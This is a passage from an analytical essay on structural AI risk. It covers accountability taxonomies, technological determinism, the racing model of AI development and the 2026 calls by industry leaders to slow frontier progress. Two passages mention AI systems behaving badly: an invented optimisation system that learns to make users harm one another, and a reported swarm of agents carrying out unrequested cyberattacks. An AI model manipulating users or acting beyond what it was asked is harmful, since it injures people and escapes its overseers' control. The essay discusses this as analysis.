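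### Sorting harms by accountability

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to build accountability into the classification itself. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies by whose actions led to them, whether those people were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Their method comes from safety engineering, where analysts divide failures by yes-or-no questions so that every possible case ends up somewhere. Five questions produce six types of harm:

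1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is *willful indifference*.
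5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, *state weaponization*.

One story in *TASRA* describes an invented company, X-corp, whose automated testing system tries out changes to the product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot understand the system and finds no fault, and X-corp keeps growing.

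X-corp is a unified group, and it was trying to build a very large user base, so it expected a major impact. Its employees had warned of the harm, but nobody there intended it. Critch and Russell therefore class the case as willful indifference. But the answer to the third question, whether the company anticipated the harm, depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If X-corp's managers could say that they never believed the complaints, the case would instead be classed as worse than expected. Ashton notes, though, that criminal courts sometimes treat willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Critch and Russell propose to make such denials harder by requiring companies to account for their effects on users and to build systems that auditors can understand.

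Unlike the legal scale, the taxonomy has no category for negligence, which is where Krueger wanted to place blame. Its questions cover what the creators expected, but not what they should have expected. A company that skipped an obvious test and one that ran every reasonable test can therefore both fall under "worse than expected". Critch and Russell do, however, call for professional standards to make developers predict such outcomes.

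Critch and Russell place structural risk under diffusion of responsibility in their taxonomy, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. They say that nobody in particular is primarily responsible for such harms. Shah had feared that the word "structural" would suggest something like this.

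### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch had developed the underlying idea two years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away.

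Critch then tells several versions of a story in which automated companies trade increasingly with one another until people can no longer control them. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the outcome is the same because companies that automate faster outcompete the rest. He calls this pressure a control loop, meaning a mechanism that returns the process to its course after a disturbance, and he thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid too little attention to such loops. His addition improves on the avalanche analogy because it explains why replacing one company would change so little, which the analogy only illustrates.

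Critch says that the same catastrophe can be described both as the work of many agents, each of whom played a significant part, and as the result of competitive pressure. He considers the two descriptions as compatible as chemistry and biology. He does not conclude that nobody is answerable for a disaster that no single change would have prevented.

A case with several sufficient causes shows why the conclusion does not follow. Suppose five companies run trading software on the same stock market. Engineers at each company have warned that the software will sell everything at the first sharp fall in prices, but each company uses it anyway. One morning all five systems sell at once and the market crashes. Any one company's sales would have been enough to cause the crash, so it would still have happened if one company had switched its software off. By the counterfactual test, this is a structural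 risk. But if only one company had run the software, everyone would have held it responsible, and it cannot become innocent because four others did the same thing.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern make this intuition precise in *Responsibility and Blame*. They consider a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet the votes clearly caused it. They set a voter's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that voter's choice decisive. Here, five other voters would have to switch sides, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the stock market case, the four other companies would have to hold back before the fifth made the difference, so each company's responsibility is 1/5.

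Chockler and Halpern separate blame from causal responsibility, because blame depends on what someone knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame for it, if the doctor had no idea of the side effect that caused it. The trading companies had warnings, so they do not have that excuse.

Chockler and Halpern point out that their numbers are not a theory of moral responsibility, since the numbers leave out intentions and the alternatives people had. The numbers also shrink quickly as groups grow. In an election won by 1,001 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/501. A court that divided penalties this way would barely punish the members of a large industry for a disaster they had caused together, which is close to the outcome predicted in the objection about responsibility.

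Courts need not divide responsibility like that. In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, Krueger's own example of a structural problem. The court rejected some states' argument that so many countries contribute to warming that it is difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible. It held that an injured state may separately pursue each state that broke its obligations, and that the existence of other causes does not by itself excuse a state from paying for damage. A claimant still has to prove the causal link in each case, and the court did not decide which states were at fault. Its reasoning also rested on duties that states already had under treaties and customary law. Holding AI companies responsible in the same way would require establishing what they owe to others, which structural analysis does not do.

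### Power over the rules

The objection about responsibility therefore fails if it means that structural causes rule out individual fault. The remaining objection concerns people who took no part in building or running the technology but could have changed the conditions under which others did. The climate opinion covers some of these cases, because it holds that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private polluters.

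The political theorist Maeve McKeown examines how power affects responsibility for structural harm. She starts from the philosopher Iris Marion Young's example of Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although neither she nor anyone else has done wrong. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown replies that powerful agents have more "elbow room" than ordinary people because they have more resources and more capacity to change or entrench the structure. She distinguishes injustice that nobody intended, injustice that powerful agents could relieve but allow to continue, and injustice that they deliberately perpetuate because they benefit. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she argues that responsibility differs in each case.

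Suppose that before the hypothetical market crash, a regulator had proposed halting automated trading whenever prices fell sharply, but the largest of the five companies had persuaded legislators to block the rule. On McKeown's account, this crash differs greatly from one that nobody could have foreseen. Critch and Russell would put both under diffusion of responsibility, because they first ask who created the technology. An analyst who applied the counterfactual test only to each company's decision to trade would also miss the difference. Applying the test to the lobbying would give a different result, because without the lobbying the rule might have passed and stopped the crash.

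Critch and Russell point to the oil industry's interference with regulation, warn that an AI industry could do the same much faster, and call for institutions to oversee algorithms worldwide. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the agent-agnostic idea, explains it as a reason to examine whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators. That directs an analyst to the right institutions. But Gilbert prefers explanations based on roles to those based on particular firms, and an analyst who records that a regulator was captured still has to find out who captured it.

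Krueger's post insists on blame but has the same limitation. He says we should expect negligence without regulation, but he directs his refusal to excuse it at those who research, develop and deploy AI. It was Byrnes who, trying to work out what Krueger meant, asked whether some of the blame should go to the people in government who had failed to regulate this work.

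## Allan Dafoe's argument with constructivists over technological determinism

Byrnes's question about blaming people in government assumes that they could have steered AI differently, and constructivists generally make the same assumption about technology. *On Technological Determinism* (Dafoe, 2015), published in a leading STS journal four years before the Lawfare article, argued that constructivists had underestimated how far competition limits people's choices. If Dafoe is right, the objection about necessity is at least partly mistaken, because some of the choices constructivists describe were never really open.

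Dafoe came to the subject as a doctoral student at Cornell, in a department known for constructivist research. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he recalled wanting to explain long-run patterns, such as the steady rise in transport speeds and in societies' energy use. People in the department told him that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious believed in it.

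### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the approach that Dafoe met at Cornell. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that sociologists should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. For example, they should not explain why physicists accepted X-rays and rejected N-rays, a supposed form of radiation, by saying that one belief was true and the other false. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian may not explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because whether it worked was disputed at the time.

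Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it simply dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility. Designers keep changing a machine until it reaches what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when none of the groups involved still sees a problem with it. The air tyre reached closure even though its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which did not bother sporting cyclists. Once riders began to win races on air tyres, sporting cyclists adopted them as a way to go faster.

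Someone who thinks like Dafoe would say the pneumatic tyre spread because it was faster. A constructivist would answer that speed on a track was decisive only because riders had already accepted racing as the test of a good bicycle.

### Close-up studies and long-run studies

Dafoe searched three leading STS journals for the phrase "technological determinism" and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked results from each to see how scholars used it. He concluded that it is mainly a critics' term for dismissing claims. Sixty works are a small sample, and people who believe that technology has large effects may avoid a label with such a bad reputation. The review is decent evidence of how scholars use the label, but not of whether the claims they apply it to are true.

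Dafoe uses "technological determinism" for a family of claims, some of which constructivists already accept. One is that people pursue political goals through design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Another is that large systems gain momentum, so it is hard for a country to go back once it has built spread-out cities around the car. Constructivists mostly object to the further claim that technology as a whole follows a path people do little to choose.

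In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa noticed a pattern in this disagreement. Historians who studied long periods and whole societies gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied particular decisions up close did not. Dafoe considers this a robust finding. Some constructivists explain it by saying that the broad view leaves people out, so machines seem to act by themselves. Dafoe thinks that different patterns exist at different scales, and that historians find the ones their method is suited to.

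In the interview, Dafoe illustrates this with an imaginary science of waves. Some scientists study wind, and others study the effects of throwing rocks into the water. Then somebody who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this "Moon determinist" merely because nobody could yet explain how the Moon pulls on water.

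The tide analogy is a fair defence of studying a pattern before anyone can explain it, but it is less convincing as a picture of technology. The traveller could check tides on thousands of separate coasts, whereas the world has only one history, in which societies constantly copy one another. Competition between states, unlike the Moon's pull, has also sometimes been weakened by treaties. Dafoe accepts that the lack of a mechanism is a challenge to determinists, and most of his own contribution is an attempt to supply one.

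### Competition as the mechanism

Historians who oppose determinism often say that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism.

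Dafoe's argument depends on three conditions. Societies must differ in how much wealth or military power their technology and institutions give them. They must compete hard enough for those differences to matter. And the more powerful technologies and institutions must spread, whether by growth, conquest or imitation. Where these conditions hold, technology will tend in the long run to develop in ways that bring power, even if few people want the result. Societies that started out very different will become more alike. People will keep more freedom of choice where competition is weak, as it may be on an island or during a long peace.

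A small advantage in growth builds up over time. Suppose two groups in a region start with equal economies. One adopts a new technology and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 2 per cent.

| Years | Adopters' economy (start = 1) | Refusers' economy (start = 1) | Adopters' share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 70 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 66% |
| 140 | 63 | 16 | 80% |
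| 210 | 496 | 64 | 89% |

After 70 years, the adopters have about two thirds of the region's economy without having attacked or threatened anyone, but the refusers are four times as rich as when they started. Their falling share hurts them only if relative size matters, for instance because both groups are bidding for the same land or the larger group could defeat the smaller in a war. Growth alone therefore does not force the refusers to change. For refusal to seriously harm them, the theory needs the threat of conquest or something like it.

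If a regional government imposes a safety rule on the technology, and complying lowers the adopters' growth by one percentage point, both groups grow by 2 per cent. Each then keeps half of the economy for as long as the rule lasts. The rule removes the long-run trend without changing the technology or people's motives. As with the five companies that skipped safety checks, the rule has to cover everyone, and a neighbouring region without it would grow faster.

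Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a more general one, which he calls sociotechnical selectionism. People produce many versions of a technology, and their surroundings determine which ones last. He describes several layers of selection, with psychology at the bottom, then culture, then economic and military competition, and the natural environment at the top. For example, a group that invents a new kind of art can do as it likes at first, but it needs resources to spread the art everywhere. On this account, a mild constructivism is also a special case, correct wherever the upper layers leave enough room for tastes and ideas to decide the outcome.

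Constructivists have reason to be wary of inclusion on these terms, because they think people also construct the competition by agreeing on what counts as winning. Cyclists did this when they judged tyres by race results. This account fits bicycles and many consumer markets, but it fits war less well, since a country can be invaded without agreeing to a test of strength.

### Threats that people anticipate

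Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and its officials do not design cities or set housing policy for fear of an invasion. Dafoe replied that military competition has declined, but warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. He also appealed to vicarious selection, an idea he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers can reject a bad wing by testing it in a wind tunnel, without having to build and crash a plane. Similarly, a government can imagine what would happen if it fell behind a rival, and change course before any war.

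This explains why a historian reading one ministry's records may find little sign of war even while looking at its effects. But it also makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe admits in the interview that one could "equally say" that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness, rather than competition, is driving such behaviour. He calls this a methodological challenge.

The two explanations lead to different expectations. Suppose a ministry wants an expensive weapon because it believes a rival is building one, and then learns the rival has cancelled the project. If officials were responding to a real threat, they should lose interest. If they still want the weapon and find a new reason for it, ideology is the better explanation. Unless historians make such comparisons, vicarious selection can account for any decision that people justified by pointing to a competitor, including decisions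 based on a mistake.

One of Dafoe's examples has the same problem. He cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a trend so steady that individual choices can hardly explain it. But chip makers have long planned their research and investment around the doubling. That expectation probably helped keep the trend regular, and a constructivist would ask how the doubling became the industry's target.

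### Japan and the gun

Most historical cases are hard to interpret because people usually anticipate competition and also imitate those they admire. Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had clearly resisted competitive pressure for a long time, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867. In his account, the shoguns restored a way of life with the samurai at the top. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had "lost the technology".

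In 1853, Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demonstrated their cannon. He demanded that Japan open to trade and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, the new Meiji government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only until the West forced a different one on it.

The part about guns is mostly wrong. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun* that English-language writers largely took the story from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and that Japanese historians have rejected it. In 1641, peasants in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 firearms. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 in 1687, while its warriors had 200. In one group of mountain villages with 955 households, the number of hunting guns rose from 436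 in 1745 to 586 in 1836. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking and pay gunsmiths a stipend, and production fell. But the Japanese never forgot how to make guns, and farmers used them to kill or scare off animals that ate their crops.

This correction weakens Dafoe's example more than his theory. Once the civil wars were over, Japan had few enemies at home or abroad, and its rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. The theory predicts slow military change when competition is weak, whether or not anyone renounced the gun. But Dafoe loses the clean test he wanted, in which a society deliberately rejected a powerful technology and then found that it could not keep to its decision. The shoguns' restrictions on foreign trade are closer to such a case than their policy on guns, and Perry's ships did end those restrictions.

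The case is also better evidence of constraint on Japan than on the United States. Japan's leaders had little choice once the steamships were in the bay, but nobody was threatening to conquer the United States if it left Japan alone. The U.S. government decided to send Perry, and a constructivist could study that decision like any other. Competition may leave the weaker party with hardly any choice while the stronger one still has several options. In a race to build AI, the leading companies and states would have to show that they have as little choice as Japan did.

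### Belief in inevitability as a cause

Constructivists deny that technology is beyond control, and they also ask why so many people believe it is and what effects that belief has. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt argues that determinism leaves no room for human choice, absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make, and lets them ridicule anyone who questions the direction or pace of change. She thinks scholars cannot simply dismiss determinism as crude, because it is part of how the public talks about technology.

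Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, tries to explain how belief in technological determinism has its effect. He calls the belief a governing mentality, meaning a set of unexamined assumptions that shapes political decisions. If citizens and officials believe that a technology is coming whatever they do, they only adapt to it. Nobody then steers the technology, which makes the belief look correct. His example is mid-twentieth-century American farming, when the language of "agribusiness" helped make large-scale industrial agriculture seem like the inevitable next stage. That made it easier to justify government policies that favoured it.

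Dotson's argument and Dafoe's can both be true, since real competition may drive a trend that is also stronger because people have given up resisting it. Dotson cites Dafoe's paper, and he also thinks that constructivists spent too much effort refuting a strict determinism that hardly any scholar held. Winner, whose attack on the word "risk" supplies part of the constructivist critique, often appears on lists of determinists, which Dotson considers a mistake. Winner thought that technology drives history because societies fail to subject it to political scrutiny, which they could change.

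In the interview, Dafoe responds to a version of this complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can do. Critics say that talking about AGI as inevitable takes away citizens' power to imagine something else. Dafoe answers that giving people "a naive model of what's possible" doesn't help them. He says they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, not where the system will offset it.

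He applies this to his own field. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. But he suggests that the market might have produced something similar about two years later, because badly behaved assistants do not sell. He still thinks safety research is a very good investment, and wants it to concentrate on problems the market will not solve in time. He compares this to inventing the seat belt before the car.

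An essay on the AI "revolution" by Technology and Society objects to this way of thinking, in which people expect at best to put up "guardrails" around AI when they could be deciding what should drive it. Dafoe does ask what guardrails AGI will need. Guardrails can make AI safer without addressing what should drive it, just as a seat belt makes a car safer without addressing whether a city should depend on cars.

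Dafoe leaves some room for individual choice. He told 80,000 Hours that much depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and that he joined Google DeepMind partly to advise such people. But this choice belongs mainly to company leaders and their advisers, while his critics are worried about citizens. A company that is building AGI, as DeepMind is, also benefits if people believe that somebody will build it anyway. That doesn't refute the argument, the core of which Dafoe published years before he joined the company, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that a particular development really is hard to stop.

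### Structure within constructivism

Constructivists themselves have not always paid attention to structure. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, accused the school Pinch and Bijker founded of describing the groups that negotiate over a design as though all were present and equally powerful. Its researchers found the relevant groups by asking a few participants who else mattered, then asking those people in turn, so they could easily miss a group that had been shut out from the start. Laborers, for example, could not afford the earliest bicycles, so their wishes had no influence on the design.

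Klein and Kleinman's best example is Bijker's history of the fluorescent lamp. One proposed lamp would have let households use less electricity. Lamp makers and electricity companies settled on another that gave more light and kept up electricity sales. Bijker mentions that nobody informed the public and that the lamp makers could not promote lighting without the electricity companies' help, but he doesn't develop either point. For Klein and Kleinman, these facts probably explain why that lamp was chosen. A few firms could coordinate more easily than millions of customers, and the electricity companies were strong enough to put pressure on the lamp makers.

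Klein and Kleinman define structures as "rules of play" that give some actors more resources and opportunities than others. They agree that people made these rules, but they are more interested in the rules' effects than in their origins. This complicates the objection about necessity, because even critics within STS sometimes take a structure as given to study its effects, which is a reasonable method. The objection is stronger when an analyst recommends policies as though nobody could change the rules.

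Bijker responded to criticism of this kind with the idea of a technological frame, the shared goals, theories and habits that guide how a group thinks about a technology. Klein and Kleinman welcomed it as a first step but thought Bijker still said too little about power. The same disagreement came up over Dotson's paper. Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, replied that studying beliefs is not enough. He argued that corporations and wealthy donors had built think tanks and gained control of media outlets to spread ideas like the belief that companies should innovate without asking permission. Hess wants researchers to study meaning, structure and people's actions together.

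Klein and Kleinman also asked for more attention to structure, which gives some support to the reply that structural accounts of AI risk already include what constructivists want. But they meant something different by structure. For Dafoe, it is mainly competition, which pushes every group towards whatever is most effective. In the case of the fluorescent lamp, households got a less economical product because two industries cooperated against them. A theory of competition might explain why such an arrangement breaks down after several decades, but it would not help much in explaining what happened to the households that paid for it in the meantime. To satisfy Klein and Kleinman, a structural analyst of AI would have to look for collusion and exclusion as well as rivalry.

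### Whether Dafoe answers the objection

Dafoe gives reasons for his claims about competition and the direction of technology, states the conditions under which they apply, and names cases that could count against him, so it is unfair to accuse him of taking either as given.

Dafoe and the constructivists disagree less about competition than they seem to. He says in the interview that if states could coordinate globally, they could limit their use of AI to what was safe, even with technical safety problems only partly solved. This implies that competition is a strong pressure but that people could reduce it by agreement, as in the example of the safety rule. Constructivists would add that a powerful country or company can sometimes reduce it alone, and Perry's voyage lends this some support.

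Dafoe and the constructivists disagree about how far people can choose technology's direction. Dafoe thinks scholars have exaggerated how often early choices sent technology down one path when another was just as good. In AI, for example, the basic methods for training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. He argues that if nobody had discovered them by the time computing became cheap, some student would soon have done so. On this view, people can influence when a technology arrives and which safety measures arrive with it, but they can rarely choose a different technology. Constructivists who want the public to decide what kind of AI to build, or whether to build it, will not find support for that in his work.

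Dafoe's theory is therefore a rival to constructivism on the direction of technology and a partial answer to it on competition. A defender of the structural view can say that one of its founders took the constructivists seriously and gave reasons for disagreeing with them.

Evidence could partly settle the disagreement. Constructivists would have a strong case if they could point to technologies that offered a large military or economic advantage but that rival societies left alone for generations, without a treaty or a dominant power restraining them. Dafoe's case would be stronger if historians found that leading powers, and not only those trying to catch up, had attempted to slow down and suffered badly as a result.

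## The AI race as a cause of risk and as a story that feeds it

AI developers often predict that if one of them slowed down alone, it would lose to a less careful one. On the structural account, the race is a fact about their situation. Constructivists suspect that people also create the race by describing one another as rivals. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked for a slower race, which both accounts need to explain.

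### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the structural account into mathematical form. It was written for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

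A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, *e*. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

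Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

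*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take every precaution.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
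|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

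In the model, knowledge about capabilities can, surprisingly, make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to keep up. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent.

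The model also shows why restraint by one team may achieve little. If one of the two teams that each chose a safety level of 1/2 switches to full precautions and the other does not react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent. With five teams and the same enmity, one team's switch leaves the risk at almost exactly 80 per cent. Yet if all the teams took full precautions, the risk would disappear and each would be just as likely to win as before. In the version where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the teams therefore endanger everyone without improving their own chances.

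Armstrong and colleagues do not treat this outcome as inevitable. They suggest building trust between nations, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI for which cutting corners brings little advantage, although they think the technology itself largely determines how much advantage it brings. These proposals partly answer the objection about necessity. But enmity is just a number in the model, with no account of how it arose, and only the teams make choices.

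### Where enmity comes from

The political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote the best-known constructivist account of rivalry, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). Many scholars of international relations held that states must fend for themselves and fear one another because no authority stands above them. Wendt agreed that there was no such authority but denied that fear followed from its absence. He imagined two actors meeting for the first time, with no reason yet to regard each other as enemies or friends. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and after many exchanges each has a settled idea of what the other is and what it wants from the relationship. British missiles therefore meant something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did.

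Wendt thought that talk alone could not end a rivalry between states. Once two states expect hostility, each one's defensive measures confirm the other's fears, and a single aggressive state can force its neighbours to arm. His main example of a way out was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who made concessions without waiting for equal ones in return. These concessions made it harder for Western governments to keep seeing the Soviet Union as an enemy.

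Wendt's argument explains where the teams' enmity and interests come from, which the racing model leaves out. If two teams know nothing about capabilities and politicians' speeches raise their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk in the table rises from 0 to 50 per cent, although the technology and the number of teams are the same. A structural analyst could accept this and add speeches to the list of causes. But Wendt thought that actors also acquire their interests through such exchanges, so he would also ask how the teams came to regard building AI first as a prize.

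*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) makes a similar argument about AI. It considers the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners. It accepts that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for AI. But a government that believes it is in a race will see caution as falling behind, and if it speeds up for that reason, it gives its rival evidence of a race.

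In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand Minutemen. If the Soviet threat alone had driven the programme, better information should have shrunk it. A defender of the structural account could answer that the Soviet Union did build a large arsenal later, though by then it was also responding to the American one.

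Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people had overstated the race between the United States and China, especially the idea that both were racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He feared that the story could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI.

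Legal critics writing in Lawfare describe the same tactic in a campaign to stop American states from regulating AI. A lobbyist argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country in its race with China. The critics reply that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI spreads so easily that rivals soon copy whatever the leader does. If they are right, the racing model exaggerates the prize for finishing first. The model is least reliable here because it assumes that one team's success ends the competition.

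This research is good evidence for the reply. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge centres concerned with the future of AI and existential risk, and published a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Armstrong and colleagues thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussions of the racing model. So researchers in the field knew early on that talk of a race could help cause one. The Transformer article also discusses who profits from calling the competition a race, which partly meets the objection about definitions.

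These few publications, written by overlapping groups of people, are weaker evidence if the reply is meant to cover the field as a whole. They also discuss race rhetoric mainly because it could make a disaster more likely. Constructivists would want researchers to examine their own account of catastrophic risk in the same way, including who gains money or influence when governments accept it.

### Company heads ask for a slower race

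In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, observed that the letter did not define these tools.

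OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, endorsed the letter. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had co-written ten years earlier, left out economics and policy. Now he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Companies had to improve their models more slowly, he argued, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every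 leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

The heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed on social media the same day that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the whole exchange took nine hours.

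At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He also wanted a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

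### What the six-week delay achieved

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used a model to estimate that a leading company's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This may not prove the structural account, but it seems to support it, since by this estimate the company's restraint barely delayed the danger.

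But Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research, so the effect could be small even if it had no rivals. To tell the two explanations apart, the forecasters would have to estimate the effect of every company delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks. A much larger effect would show that competition had cancelled out most of Anthropic's restraint. If the effect were still only a few days, the better explanation would be that delaying a pretraining run has little effect while other research continues.

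The forecasters' other estimates suggest that the kind of restraint matters a great deal. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland writes that keeping this promise throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a shorter wait before using each model would delay automation more than a longer postponement of a single training run.

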